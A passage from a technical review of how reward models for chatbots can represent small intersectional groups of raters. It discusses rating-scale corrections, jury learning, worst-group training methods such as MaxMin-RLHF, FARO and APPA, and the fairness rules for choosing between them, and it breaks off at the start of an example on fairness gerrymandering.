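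The model adds the three adjustments together, so it assumes that being young changes a Black American's preferences in the same way as a White American's. There were probably enough participants to test this assumption roughly. The attributes form 36 cells in the United States and 60 in Britain, with about 244 people per cell on average. Participants made about one comparison each, so a typical cell would have about 18 comparisons involving any given chatbot. That is too few to estimate each cell separately, but partial pooling could show whether cells differ at all from what the sum of the adjustments predicts.

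### What comparisons cannot reveal about a group

Comparisons remove a rater's general leniency, whatever its source, because it raises both scores equally. If women are stricter than men, and South Asian women stricter still, comparisons cannot show either difference, however many people take part. They can show that South Asian women put more weight on caution, because that changes the gap between the scores of a cautious response and a bold one. Every group term in a comparison model therefore has to be attached to a feature. The term for women is an interaction between gender and caution, and the cell term is an interaction between gender, ethnicity and caution, so the cell term usually takes even more people to estimate than an ordinary interaction.

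On a rating scale, leniency does not cancel:

rating = leniency + sum of (weight × amount of feature) + residual

Leniency matters when a company has to decide whether a response is acceptable at all, which a choice between two responses cannot show.

Some comparison models do include an offset for each rater, but it has a different meaning. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, asked eight clinicians to rate possible answers to questions about psychiatric care from 0 to 100, then turned the ratings into comparisons. Their formula is

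P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(γ + α(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

where βᵢ and βⱼ are the answers' scores, and α and γ belong to the clinician. The slope α measures how sharply the clinician distinguishes between answers. The offset γ lies outside the difference between scores, so it survives, but it favours whichever answer comes first in the formula. If γ is 0.5 and two answers have equal scores, the formula gives i a 62% chance of beating j and j a 62% chance of beating i. An offset like this can represent a habit of picking the first option, but not leniency. Lamparth and colleagues regard differences in strictness between clinicians as real differences of professional judgement, yet turning the ratings into comparisons removes them.

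### PRISM

PRISM, a collection of chatbot feedback, contains both ratings and comparisons. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries answered a survey about themselves and how they wanted AI to behave. They then wrote opening prompts and rated replies from up to four chatbots on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. The highest-rated chatbot continued the conversation and offered two replies at each later turn.

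The participants produced 68,371 ratings, about 46 each. Researchers can turn these into comparisons by treating the higher-rated reply as the winner. *EXACT* (2026) reports an average of about 19.5 comparisons per person, with only about ten for some people. It also reports that reward models trained separately for each person were 50%, 55% and 59% accurate on PRISM across three base models, little better than guessing.

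### Correcting for each rater's use of the scale

*PEBS*, a method by Arnav Raj, uses PRISM's ratings to learn how each person uses the scale. It has four steps.

1. Train one reward model on comparisons from many people. Raj's version predicted 64% of choices correctly for people it had not been trained on.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that converts the model's score into that person's rating: rating = slope × score + offset. The offset measures leniency, and the slope measures how far the person's ratings spread out as the model's scores rise.
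3. Estimate how much slopes and offsets really vary between people. To do this, take the variance of the fitted values and subtract the part that chance would produce.
4. Shrink each person's slope and offset towards the population average, more strongly for people with fewer ratings.

In PRISM, people's offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and single ratings scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 23.5. The model's estimate therefore keeps about 56% of a person's unusual leniency if they gave six ratings and about 91% if they gave 46.

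The next table shows the typical error in predicting ratings left out of the fit, for 1,394 people.

| Method | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model's scores without a correction | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines, shrunk to the population | 23.33 |

Most of the improvement came from giving each person a separate line. Shrinkage added only 0.4 points, because most people had enough ratings to fit a line reasonably well without it. It matters more for people with few ratings. Separate lines matched the common line only once people had 20 ratings each, whereas shrunk lines beat it with five or more. With about three ratings, even shrunk lines did worse.

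The 8.58% reduction from 25.52 to 23.33 is probably larger than developers would see on new conversations, because the test could use some ratings from a conversation to predict others from the same conversation. When Raj left out whole conversations, the reduction was 5.88%. The correction also made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. It pulls raters with few ratings most strongly towards the average, so if these raters come mainly from under-represented groups, it removes more of what distinguishes those groups. The paper recommends checking minority raters separately when such cases matter.

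None of this can change which response a person is predicted to prefer. If the slope is positive, then

slope × score of A + offset > slope × score of B + offset

exactly when A has the higher score. The correction stretches and shifts a person's scores but keeps them in the same order, so accuracy on comparisons was 68.34% both with the common line and with the shrunk ones. (One of the 1,394 people had a slightly negative slope, which made no difference to the result.) The method therefore cannot restore a preference that pooling has removed. If the shared reward model scores A above B, the corrected scores favour A for everyone with a positive slope, including a group whose members nearly all prefer B.

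The correction can still change how confident the predictions are. The average Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons fell by 5.7%, though the loss on the typical comparison barely changed. The paper attributes the improvement to raters with unusual offsets, but a rater's offset cancels within a pair, so the improvement must have come from the slopes. Correcting offsets alone reduced the rating error by 7.46%, while correcting slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. Most of the reduction in rating error therefore came from correcting for leniency, which doesn't affect comparisons, and this limits the method's value for ordinary preference training.

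Raj also relabelled comparisons using the corrected scores and trained new models on the relabelled data, which raised accuracy on new people by 9 to 13 percentage points. But the corrected scores rank each person's responses in the same order as the shared reward model does, so this gain probably came from replacing people's noisy choices with the reward model's predictions.

Demographics barely predicted the fitted lines. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency against the slope and the offset. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained significant, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance. For two groups of equal size, that is a difference in leniency of about 3 points on a 100-point scale. This is good evidence that demographic groups cannot stand in for individuals when correcting for how raters use the scale.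 The analysis provides little evidence about whether groups want different responses, and it did not include ethnicity or any combination of attributes.

### Choosing a jury

An earlier method predicted each rater's judgements and let developers decide whose should count. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) applied it to the toxicity collection in *Jury Learning*. Their model combines a language model, which represents the comment, with techniques from film recommendation systems. It learns a representation of each rater and of the rater's groups, and predicts how that person would score a comment no one has rated.

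A moderator then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The software draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median of the averages. The moderator can also see how often another jury of the same composition would have reached a different verdict.

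Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries to judge whether comments were toxic. The share of non-White people was 2.9 times as large in these juries as in the dataset, and the share of nonbinary people was 31.5 times as large. Using these juries changed 14% of classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' scores were off by an average of 0.62 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

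In another test, the model's average error was 0.61 when it received both the rater's identity and their groups, and 0.81 when it received only the groups. Adding the rater's identity therefore improved predictions considerably, but some of this gain probably comes from differences in how lenient raters are. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding or subtracting a constant for each rater made toxicity predictions much more accurate. Because the scores are ratings, a model given the rater's identity can learn that constant.

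Unlike a majority vote, jury learning makes the choice of whose views count explicit. But reserving seats for a small cell, like giving it extra weight, adds no information about it. The toxicity collection has about seven raters per demographic combination, so every jury may fill a combination's seat from the same few people. Drawing thousands of juries shows how much the verdict depends on which of those people are chosen, but not how much it would change if the dataset had recruited other members of the cell.

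### Learning which attributes matter

*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) describes DiADEM, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each rater attribute. It turns each attribute, such as ethnicity or age, into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by a learned weight. It then combines the weighted lists with a representation of the item in two ways, by placing them side by side and by multiplying them entry by entry. The multiplication lets an attribute matter on some items and not others, as feature-specific group terms do in a comparison model.

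Training penalises the network for errors in predicting both raters' answers and how much they disagree about an item. On DICES, its predicted disagreement correlated at 0.75 with the actual disagreement. Race and age received the largest weights on both DICES and VOICED, a collection of judgements about offensive political content.

A correlation of 0.75 means that the network is fairly good at finding divisive conversations. That could help a company decide where to collect more ratings, but it doesn't show that the network can predict which groups are on which side. The weights also need to be interpreted cautiously. Doubling every number in an attribute's list and halving its weight leaves the prediction unchanged, so the ranking depends partly on how training controls the size of those numbers. A large weight for race or age may also partly reflect the habits of particular raters whom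 their attributes identify, as in *Beyond Demographics*.

Even if reliable, large weights for race and gender would not show whether Black women differ from what the two attributes predict. The network can learn combinations of attributes in its later layers, but it has no separate term for them that an analyst could inspect. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* has the same limitation. Its model has a shared pool of smaller networks, called experts, and uses the text, the rater and the rater's demographics to choose which experts make each prediction. The model might use a distinctive mixture of experts for Black women, but it does not limit how far their predictions can differ from other people's based on how many Black women are among the raters.

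### Inferring preferences from a few choices

Other methods ignore demographics and learn about a new person from that person's own choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on sets of comparisons from many people. Given a few comparisons from a new person, the network predicts that person's next choice without retraining.

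For each example, the version they analyse takes the difference in features between the two responses, with a sign that depends on which one the person chose. It averages these signed differences, then multiplies the average by a matrix learned from earlier people to estimate the new person's weights.

Sun and colleagues prove that this estimate can remain wrong even with unlimited examples, because the average levels off as preferences become stronger. Suppose there is one feature, and the two responses always differ by one unit of it. Someone with a weight of 1 chooses the response with more of the feature 73% of the time, so their average is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. Multiplying by 2.16 recovers the correct weight. Someone with a weight of 3 chooses that response 95% of the time and has an average of 0.91, but multiplying by 2.16 gives a weight of only 1.96. The network would predict that this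 person chooses the response 88% of the time instead of 95%. A network trained mostly on people with mild preferences would therefore understate the preferences of a small group that feels strongly.

The paper concludes that binary choices make correct adaptation impossible even for more expressive networks, but its proof covers only a one-layer network that has to use the same multiplication for everyone. Ordinary logistic regression has no such restriction and would recover the right weights for a person from enough varied comparisons, as long as that person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

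The proposed remedy is to record how long people take to choose, since quick choices tend to signal strong preferences. This improved predictions on simulated data and on human decisions. It may work less well for chatbot responses, because reading time depends on text length and careless raters also choose quickly.

How much people gain from a model adapted to them is a separate question, and Kirk and colleagues tested it with 530 PRISM participants who returned two years later. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

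- an unmodified Llama model;
- the same model trained on everyone's PRISM preferences;
- a version trained with a learned representation of each participant;
- a model whose instructions described the participant, either by demographics alone or with a summary of their earlier preferences as well.

Participants preferred both of the models trained on PRISM to the other two. The individually adapted model was only slightly better than the one trained on everyone's preferences. The model that relied on instructions performed about the same with demographics alone as with the fuller summary. *P-GenRM* (2026) also found that demographic descriptions were weak predictors of preferences. A small Llama model given PRISM raters' demographics predicted 53% of their choices, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons predicted 63%.

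### When groups talk about different things

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so each person judged different material. If groups tend to raise different subjects, a difference in subject matter can look like a difference in preferences. DICES and DIVE do not have this problem.

Suppose everyone prefers the more cautious response in 70% of comparisons about politics and 40% of comparisons about anything else. Politics is the subject of 60% of one group's comparisons and 20% of another's. The first group will choose the cautious response 58% of the time and the second 46%. A model that ignored the subject would give the groups different weights on caution, although their members would make the same choices given the same comparisons.

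Including the subject in the model removes this error, but two groups may still ask about different parts of a subject such as "politics". The problem grows as a conversation continues, because each participant's earlier ratings decide which chatbot writes the later replies. Participants also chose their own subjects in the comparison of 28 chatbots by Petrova and colleagues. Pairing chatbots without regard to the subject helps keep the overall ranking fair, but it does not make the groups' conversations similar.

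Differences between groups may also be hidden because the prompts people write are confounded with the groups they belong to. Kirk and colleagues note that a model trained on pooled preferences can learn which responses suit people who write certain kinds of prompt. Such a model might give a religious user the response that religious users prefer without any data about that user. This could be one reason individual adaptation added so little. The model would fail when two groups ask the same question and want different answers, which is also when a group term would be most useful.

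A mixed design, in which everyone judges some shared prompts as well as their own, would help. Researchers could estimate group terms from the shared prompts and use the rest to study what people actually ask.

### Missing cells and unknown users

For a cell with no raters, the mixed-effects model predicts from the shared and attribute terms alone, as multilevel models of ratings do. A neural network has no such default, so its prediction for an unfamiliar combination of attributes depends on how its layers extend patterns from other combinations. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, found that demographic inputs help more when training data are plentiful and the combinations in the test also appear in training. Small cells are the least likely to meet either condition. The paper on demographic experts tested whether ratings generated by a language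 model could fill sparse cells, but this approach has the same problems as prompting a model to answer as a member of a group.

After release, a chatbot usually has no information about its user's ethnicity, age or gender, so it can't select the right terms. Petrova and colleagues set the contribution of an unknown attribute to zero. For unfamiliar users, the individually adapted model in *PRISM-X* uses a generic representation trained on everyone's preferences. Both defaults are sensible, but they treat an unknown user as roughly average, so a member of a small group gets little benefit from the terms that developers estimated for that group.

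The chatbot could work out the user's preferences from their choices, and it could do so faster if the group's choices differ more from everyone else's. Suppose 2% of users belong to a group that chooses B 90% of the time, while everyone else chooses B 10% of the time. After one choice of B, the probability that the user belongs to the group is 16%. After two it is 62%, and after three it is 94%. If the rates were 60% and 40% instead, the user would have to choose B about ten more times than A before membership became more likely than not.

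Developers could also ask users what they want. Participants in *PRISM-X* were more favourable to systems that ask for their preferences directly than to those that infer them from demographics, past chats or psychological profiles. A system that asks doesn't have to guess someone's ethnicity from their writing, and it works for people whose preferences differ from their group's.

### Why cell terms are rare

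None of these methods has a separate cell term with its own variance. *PEBS* and Sun and colleagues' method model individuals, and the comparison of 28 chatbots adds up single attributes. Jury learning, DiADEM and the network of experts take several attributes as input and may learn combinations of them, but they do not report how far a cell departs from the sum of its attributes or how uncertain that departure is. For intersectional preferences, the mixed-effects model is therefore mostly a proposal. Its parts are standard, but these studies don't show whether the cell term improves a reward model.

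Individual adaptation had a small benefit in *PRISM-X*, which gives some reason to expect modest gains from cell terms. A person's own weights already include the effects of their attributes and cell, so a cell term would be unnecessary if those weights were estimated perfectly. But with about 20 comparisons per person, the estimates are far from perfect, and a cell term could use data from everyone in the cell. The average benefit across 530 people could also hide a large benefit for a few of them. A direct test would be to fit the model with and without cell terms, then compare its predictions for new members of each cell on prompts that every group had judged.

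## Training for the group served worst

Even if developers know what every group prefers, they have to decide how a single chatbot should respond when those preferences differ. Ordinary training maximises the average result, while a worst-group objective is meant to improve the result for whichever group the model serves worst.

### Where the two rules differ

Suppose a company has two versions of a chatbot, X and Y, and knows what share of each group would be satisfied with each version.

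| | Share of users | Satisfied with X | Satisfied with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70% | 85% | 70% |
| Group 2 | 25% | 75% | 65% |
| Group 3 | 5% | 45% | 60% |
| Average over users | | 81% | 68% |
| Average over groups | | 68% | 65% |
| Worst group | | 45% | 60% |

X scores higher on both averages, but the worst-group rule selects Y. Among 1,000 users, switching from X to Y would satisfy about 8 more people in group 3 and 130 fewer in the other two. The rule would still select Y if those losses were larger, as long as more than 45% of each group were satisfied.

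*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a company that trains on everyone's pooled labels has chosen a rule for combining preferences, perhaps without meaning to. The survey describes worst-group training as one way to make that rule explicit.

### MaxMin-RLHF

After proving that one pooled reward can fit a distinctive group badly, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an alternative, MaxMin-RLHF. It looks for the language model that maximises

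lowest average reward among the groups − β × (divergence from the earlier model)

The algorithm doesn't need raters' demographics. It uses expectation–maximisation to cluster raters by their choices, then trains the language model.

1. Start with one reward model for each cluster.
2. For each rater, work out how probable each reward model makes that person's recorded choices. Assign the rater to the cluster whose model makes them most probable.
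3. Refit each reward model on the comparisons from the raters now in its cluster.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
5. Score the language model's responses with every reward model, and find the cluster with the lowest average.
6. Update the language model to raise that cluster's score, then return to step 5, where a different cluster may now be lowest.

Sorting raters into clusters works best when the clusters disagree sharply. If members of one cluster choose A 90% of the time and members of the other choose it 10% of the time, 20 comparisons per person place almost everyone correctly. If the rates are 60% and 40%, the same 20 comparisons put about 19% of raters in the wrong cluster, even with perfect reward models.

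Developers also choose the number of clusters in advance. With only two, a group that makes up 2% of raters will normally fall into a cluster with a larger group, and step 5 will never evaluate the small group's result separately. A cluster may have nothing to do with identity. If careless raters formed one, the algorithm would optimize for their ratings.

Another problem with Step 5 is that it compares scores from separately fitted reward models. Adding five to every score in one cluster's model would not change how well the model fits that cluster's choices, but it would make the cluster look better off. The published algorithm does not put the scores on a common scale, so which cluster it picks as worst off could depend on an arbitrary constant.

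The 2024 experiments involved only two groups at a time. In the first experiment, 80% of the artificial preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. GPT-2, a small language model, wrote positive but long reviews when trained on one pooled reward, and positive, short ones when trained with MaxMin-RLHF. A review can be both positive and short, so neither group had to give up much.

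The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 simulated 40 raters in each group, 30 for training and 10 for testing. After four rounds of sorting, every rater was in the right cluster. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the original model's, with the two groups' results separated by a slash.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, groups 1:1 | One reward, groups 10:1 |
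|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF seems to have used equal numbers of raters from each group, so the fairer comparison is with the 1:1 column, where it leads by 1 to 8 points. With 50 test prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points, so the shared direction of all six differences is more convincing than the size of any one. Every group was much larger than a cell of five raters.

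### Weights that rise with the loss

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied the worst-group idea to direct preference optimisation. Its method, GRPO, is unrelated to the better-known training method with the same initials. The loss on a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice, and the method aims to minimise the largest of the groups' average losses.

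To do this, the algorithm gives each group a weight. At each step it draws a comparison at random and multiplies the weight of that comparison's group by

e^(η × loss × N/N_g)

where η is a step size, N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from the group. It then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, and updates the model in proportion to the group's weight and N/N_g. Suppose three groups start with equal weights and have steady losses of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Multiplying each weight by e^(0.5 × loss) ten times would change them to 14%, 23% and 63%.

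The factor N/N_g compensates for comparisons from small groups coming up less often. For a group that supplies 2% of the data, the factor is 50, so each of its comparisons has a large effect, and one careless choice can sharply change both the group weights and the model.

A high loss also doesn't mean that the model serves a group badly. The lowest average loss any model can reach is 0.67 for a group whose members split 60–40 on every pair, but 0.33 for a group whose members split 90–10. The algorithm may therefore keep raising the weight of a group whose members disagree with one another, even though no model could do much better for it. This could easily happen to a group defined by a broad label, such as the nine "Asian women" in DICES, who agreed with one another unusually rarely.

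The method also adds each rater's group to the prompt, so the model can learn to answer different groups differently. This avoids some of the conflict between groups, but only if the chatbot has information about its user's group, which it usually doesn't.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that a pure worst-group objective may be too conservative and may worsen the average. They offer a mixture:

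loss = (1 − χ) × (weighted average of the groups' losses) + χ × (largest group loss)

When χ is 0, only the average counts, and when χ is 1, only the worst group does. If the same mixture is applied to satisfaction in the example above, Y overtakes X once χ exceeds 0.18 if the average counts every group equally, or 0.45 if it counts every user equally. It is therefore hard to discuss the right value of χ without first deciding how to weight the average. The paper leaves the choice of χ to future work.

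Its first experiments used two artificial groups and 300 comparisons in total. When the groups differed only in size, giving the smaller group's comparisons more weight worked nearly as well as the new method. The new method had a clearer advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn.

The experiment with real opinions used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan to train Gemma-2B, another small language model. Each country had between 309 and 712 questions. For each question, the country's most popular answer was the preferred response and a random alternative was the rejected one. Worst-group training lowered the largest loss among the countries and narrowed the gap between them.

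Each of these groups had hundreds of training examples, and each example was based on a national survey rather than a single rater's choice. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two that started out worst were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most questions. The experiment shows that the method can help a group whose answers are hard to predict, but it does not test the method on a group with little data.

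### When the smallest group looks worst

When some groups are small, a worst-group objective can single out a group because of sampling error. Suppose a model satisfies exactly 70% of the people in each of 20 groups. Ten of the groups have 1,000 raters each and ten have 10. The standard error of the measured satisfaction rate is 1.4 points for a large group and 14.5 for a small one. On average, the lowest measured rate will be 47% among the small groups and about 68% among the large ones. The group that looks worst will be a small one about 99% of the time.

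Worst-group training would then concentrate on a cell that the model serves as well as any other. Ten new raters from that cell would be 70% satisfied on average, so the problem would seem to disappear even if the company did nothing. If the company had trained the model to suit the first ten raters, the model might have learned their quirks and served everyone else worse. A large model can also memorise ten people's comparisons. The loss on those comparisons would then fall and training would shift weight to another group, although the model might serve new members of the cell no better than before.

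Partial pooling reduces this problem but can hide a group that really is served badly. If groups' true satisfaction typically varies by 5 points around 70%, the estimate for a cell of ten keeps only about 11% of the observed difference from that average. A cell that scores 47% by chance is estimated at 68%, which is sensible. But a cell whose true figure is 40% would be estimated at about 67% on average, and a worst-group objective would probably overlook it.

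The amount of data needed depends partly on how similar the groups are. MaxMin-RLHF came without statistical guarantees, and *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) derives one. The additional data that the worst-group objective requires, compared with ordinary training, can grow as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest difference between groups in how varied their preferred responses are. Halving Δ can therefore multiply the additional requirement by 16. The paper's own method learns features that the groups share, and its advantage over MaxMin-RLHF was greatest when the minority was small, as with partial pooling.

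### FARO's guarantee

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) state the dependence on small groups directly in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*. Their method, FARO, trains a reward model to predict preferences while limiting the differences between groups. In the simplest version, the average probability that the reward model gives to the preferred response must be about the same for every group. A second version applies the limit separately to comparisons that the model ranks correctly and incorrectly. A third applies it within each level of another attribute, such as age, that may legitimately affect the answer.

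Training adds a penalty for each violated limit and raises the penalty until the violation shrinks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the remaining violation among new data is at most

ρ + (a term of order R/√T) + (a term of order √(log(1/δ) / n_min))

Here ρ is the error from stopping each round of fitting early, T is the number of rounds and R is the largest penalty allowed. More computation can reduce the first two terms. The third depends on n_min, the number of observations in the smallest group. Ignoring constants, the third term has these values at δ = 0.05.

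| Observations in the smallest group | Third term |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.055 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 |

The violation is a difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1. A guarantee that it is below roughly 0.55 rules out very little. The real difference may be much smaller, but ten observations are not enough to establish that.

Guarantees of this kind normally assume independent observations. Ten raters who make 50 comparisons each produce 500 observations, for which the formula gives 0.08. If ratings by the same person correlate at 0.3, as in the earlier example, the 500 observations are equivalent to only 32 independent ones, and the formula gives 0.31.

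Choi and colleagues extend FARO to intersections by treating each combination of attributes (a cell) as a separate group. To limit computation, they compare each cell with one reference cell instead of with every other cell, which reduces the number of comparisons for 30 cells from 435 to 29. The method can therefore handle many cells, but each added attribute makes the smallest cell smaller and the guarantee weaker.

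FARO's group labels can also describe the prompt or the user instead of the rater. For example, a question about whether Alice or Bob is better at maths could have a label for sex, whoever rated the answers. Treating the people mentioned in a prompt fairly is a different goal from learning what raters in a small group want, and a reward model could achieve one without the other.

The published tests mainly concern the first goal. The researchers trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. On questions that don't give enough information to answer, the simplest version reduced the Gemma 2 model's bias score from 14.7 to 6.8. For two other small models, the score fell from 11.9 to 9.2 and from 11.4 to 9.1. The researchers compared these results with the original language models, not with an ordinary reward model trained on PRISM,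 so some of the improvement may come from the additional training rather than the fairness limits.

### Between the average and the minimum

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, adjust the groups' weights during training without ever ignoring a group. Each group keeps its data private and returns only a reward between 0 and 1 for each response. The common range avoids MaxMin-RLHF's problem with arbitrary constants. APPA then keeps a running score for each group:

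new score = 0.8 × old score + 0.2 × latest average reward

APPA weights each group in proportion to e^((1 − score)/0.1), so groups with lower scores get more weight. Three groups with scores of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60 would have weights of 6%, 17% and 77%. If their scores were 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84, the weights would be 30%, 33% and 37%. When rewards are nearly equal across groups, APPA returns to a plain average.

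The researchers trained three small models to match the opinions of countries in one survey and of American groups in another. APPA raised the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging, and usually had a better overall average than training only for the lowest group score. On the American survey, however, the smallest model averaged 0.82 when trained for the lowest score and 0.78 with APPA. In a task that involved ranking answers, training for the lowest score also gave one model a slightly better worst-group score, 0.294 against 0.285.

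Each American group shared a single attribute, such as being Protestant, male or Republican, so the tests included no intersections. The rewards also depended on how closely the model's answers matched another model's predictions of each group's opinions, not the survey results. If those predictions were poor for a small group, APPA could score well without representing that group's opinions.

The running score smooths out changes between training steps, but it can't correct for an unusual sample of raters. If a cell's reward is based on ten raters, every step relies on the same ten, so averaging over hundreds of steps doesn't remove their quirks.

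### Pooling or fitting each intersection

Designers of a worst-group method for intersections must also choose whether it learns about each cell separately. Ling and Ziani (2026), in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, studied this choice in systems that recommend items and learn from the resulting ratings. One method learned separately for every combination of groups. Two others kept one table of ratings per group and used it for all the group's members, including those who also belonged to other groups.

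The simulations covered two settings, each with 15 items. The first was based on eight book clubs on the website Goodreads, and readers in several clubs had the average of those clubs' tastes. Pooling worked better than separate learning in this setting, especially for rare combinations of clubs. But one pooled method did worse than separate learning on common combinations when it had to recommend five books at once, because it could draw them from only one club's list.

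The second setting used ratings from BoardGameGeek, a website for board games, and nine groups based on the games' themes. Each combination of groups had its own average ratings, which did not have to resemble those of the larger groups. Separate learning usually did at least as well as pooling.

The results depend heavily on how the researchers built the two settings. The first assumed that main effects determine a combination's tastes, while the second allowed large interactions and left out games that everybody liked. The second may also exaggerate real differences, because the simulation treated each combination's observed average as its true taste, and part of that average is chance when a combination has few users. The study therefore shows when each approach works, but not which situation is more common among raters of chatbots.

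Ling and Ziani also prove that with any method, in the hardest cases, a group's total loss from poor recommendations grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of visits its members make. The average loss per visit therefore shrinks no faster than one over that square root, so halving it takes four times as many visits. A recommender keeps receiving ratings from a small group, but a reward model trained on a fixed dataset gets no new ones.

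### Spending a feedback budget on chosen people

Reweighting adds no information about a small group, so a company might do better to change whose feedback it buys. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that can afford human labels for 20% of its comparisons and uses a language model's predictions for the rest. The predictions are less accurate for some people than for others.

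Their method, WAPA, chooses one comparison at a time. The value of asking a particular person about a particular comparison is roughly

expected reduction in error × person's weight × (person's current label quality + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Label quality is 1 minus the average squared error of a person's labels. Each person's weight depends on a setting γ, and with γ = 2, members of a chosen group count twice as much as other people. The exponent ρ sets how much priority goes to people whose labels are poor. When ρ = 1, the current quality of a person's labels makes no difference, and as ρ becomes very negative, the rule approaches considering only the person with the lowest label quality. When ρ = −5, the same reduction in error counts about 1.6 times as much for someone whose label quality is 0.77 as for someone at 0.87.

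The first model's errors can't be measured before the labels are collected, so WAPA estimates them by comparing that model's predictions with those of three other models. If all four models make the same mistakes about a small group, their predictions will agree, and WAPA will underestimate the error and give low priority to collecting labels from that group's members.

The main experiments used artificial people with synthetic preferences. Doubling the chosen group's weight, with ρ = 1, gave that group more than a third of the budget, though it made up a tenth of the people. The quality of its labels rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while the averages for everyone and for the worst-represented tenth both fell. Combining γ = 2 with ρ = −5 made these declines smaller. Compared with no priorities, the chosen group gained about 4 points and the overall average fell by 0.1 to 0.2.

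Better labels did not produce equally large differences between trained models. In two of the collections, model accuracy varied by no more than 0.13 points across four settings of γ and ρ, whether measured for the chosen group, the worst-represented tenth or everyone together. Choosing comparisons with WAPA instead of at random improved accuracy by at least 0.37 points, so in this experiment the method of choosing comparisons affected accuracy more than which people the budget favoured.

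The chosen group was a random tenth of the artificial people, so its members had no particular preferences in common. The experiment therefore tests whether WAPA can direct a budget to a chosen group, but not whether doing so would help a real subgroup. WAPA also collects more answers only from people already in the pool, while a cell of five raters usually has a greater need for more people.

### Which rule is fair?

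Even with perfect data, a company would have to choose a rule for distributing benefit across groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines three possible rules. An egalitarian rule requires the expected benefit to be equal for all groups. A maximin rule selects the option that is best for the worst-off group. A sufficientarian rule requires every group to reach a minimum and accepts inequality above it.

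The argument for averaging over users is that it counts every person equally. Switching from X to Y would disappoint 130 people to please about 8, and it is hard to explain to the 130 why their satisfaction should count for so much less. The usual reply is that the same small group may lose on question after question, because small gains for many people can outweigh even a serious loss to the group, such as regular exposure to slurs that other users don't recognise.

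The worst-group rule protects against this, but it depends on how the company draws the groups. Grouping people only by single attributes can hide the worst-off group. But each further division tends to lower the worst group's score, partly by chance, and if the company keeps dividing, the rule ends up giving priority to one person. The rule also gives influence to any group that is hard to please, whatever the reason. If a cluster of raters prefers racist answers, a model that refuses to write them will serve that cluster worst. Developers would have to decide which preferences count before applying the rule.

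Equality has a different weakness, because a company can achieve it by making the model worse for everybody else. A version that satisfied 45% of each group would be equal, but no group would prefer it to X.

A minimum threshold avoids both extremes. With a threshold of 40%, X and Y both pass and the company can choose X for its higher average. With a threshold of 55%, only Y passes. The number is hard to justify, since a small change in it can reverse the decision. A company also needs a rule for cases in which no model brings every group up to the minimum. Counting how many groups pass would encourage it to help those just below the threshold and neglect those furthest below it. According to *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026), many writers reject such counting, including some who support thresholds. Most give priority to people below the threshold, and many give more priority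 to those further below.

These rules are closer in practice than the dispute suggests. Ding and colleagues prove that dividing a feedback budget to maximise the plain average can leave a group below its minimum even when the budget could have met every group's minimum. But if the groups don't overlap and all the minimums are achievable, some weighted average with fixed weights is maximised by an allocation that meets them all. Intersectional cells don't overlap, because each person belongs to exactly one, but broader groups such as "women" and "Black people" do.

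A company still has to check the threshold against data. If six of a cell's ten raters are satisfied, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 90%, so the company can't tell whether the cell has reached 55%. If it assumed that the cell had passed until there was evidence otherwise, it could overlook small groups by not recruiting them. Assuming that the cell had failed until enough raters showed otherwise would give the company a reason to recruit more.

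## Evaluating models by intersectional subgroup

A company has to measure how well its model serves each group, whichever rule it adopts. It can miss a group that the model serves badly if it only breaks results down by single attributes, and it can find unfairness where there is none if the groups are very small.

### Fair by race and by gender, unfair to the combinations

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) illustrate the first problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* with an imaginary population made up of equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. A system approves every Black man and every White woman, and rejects everyone else.

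| | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
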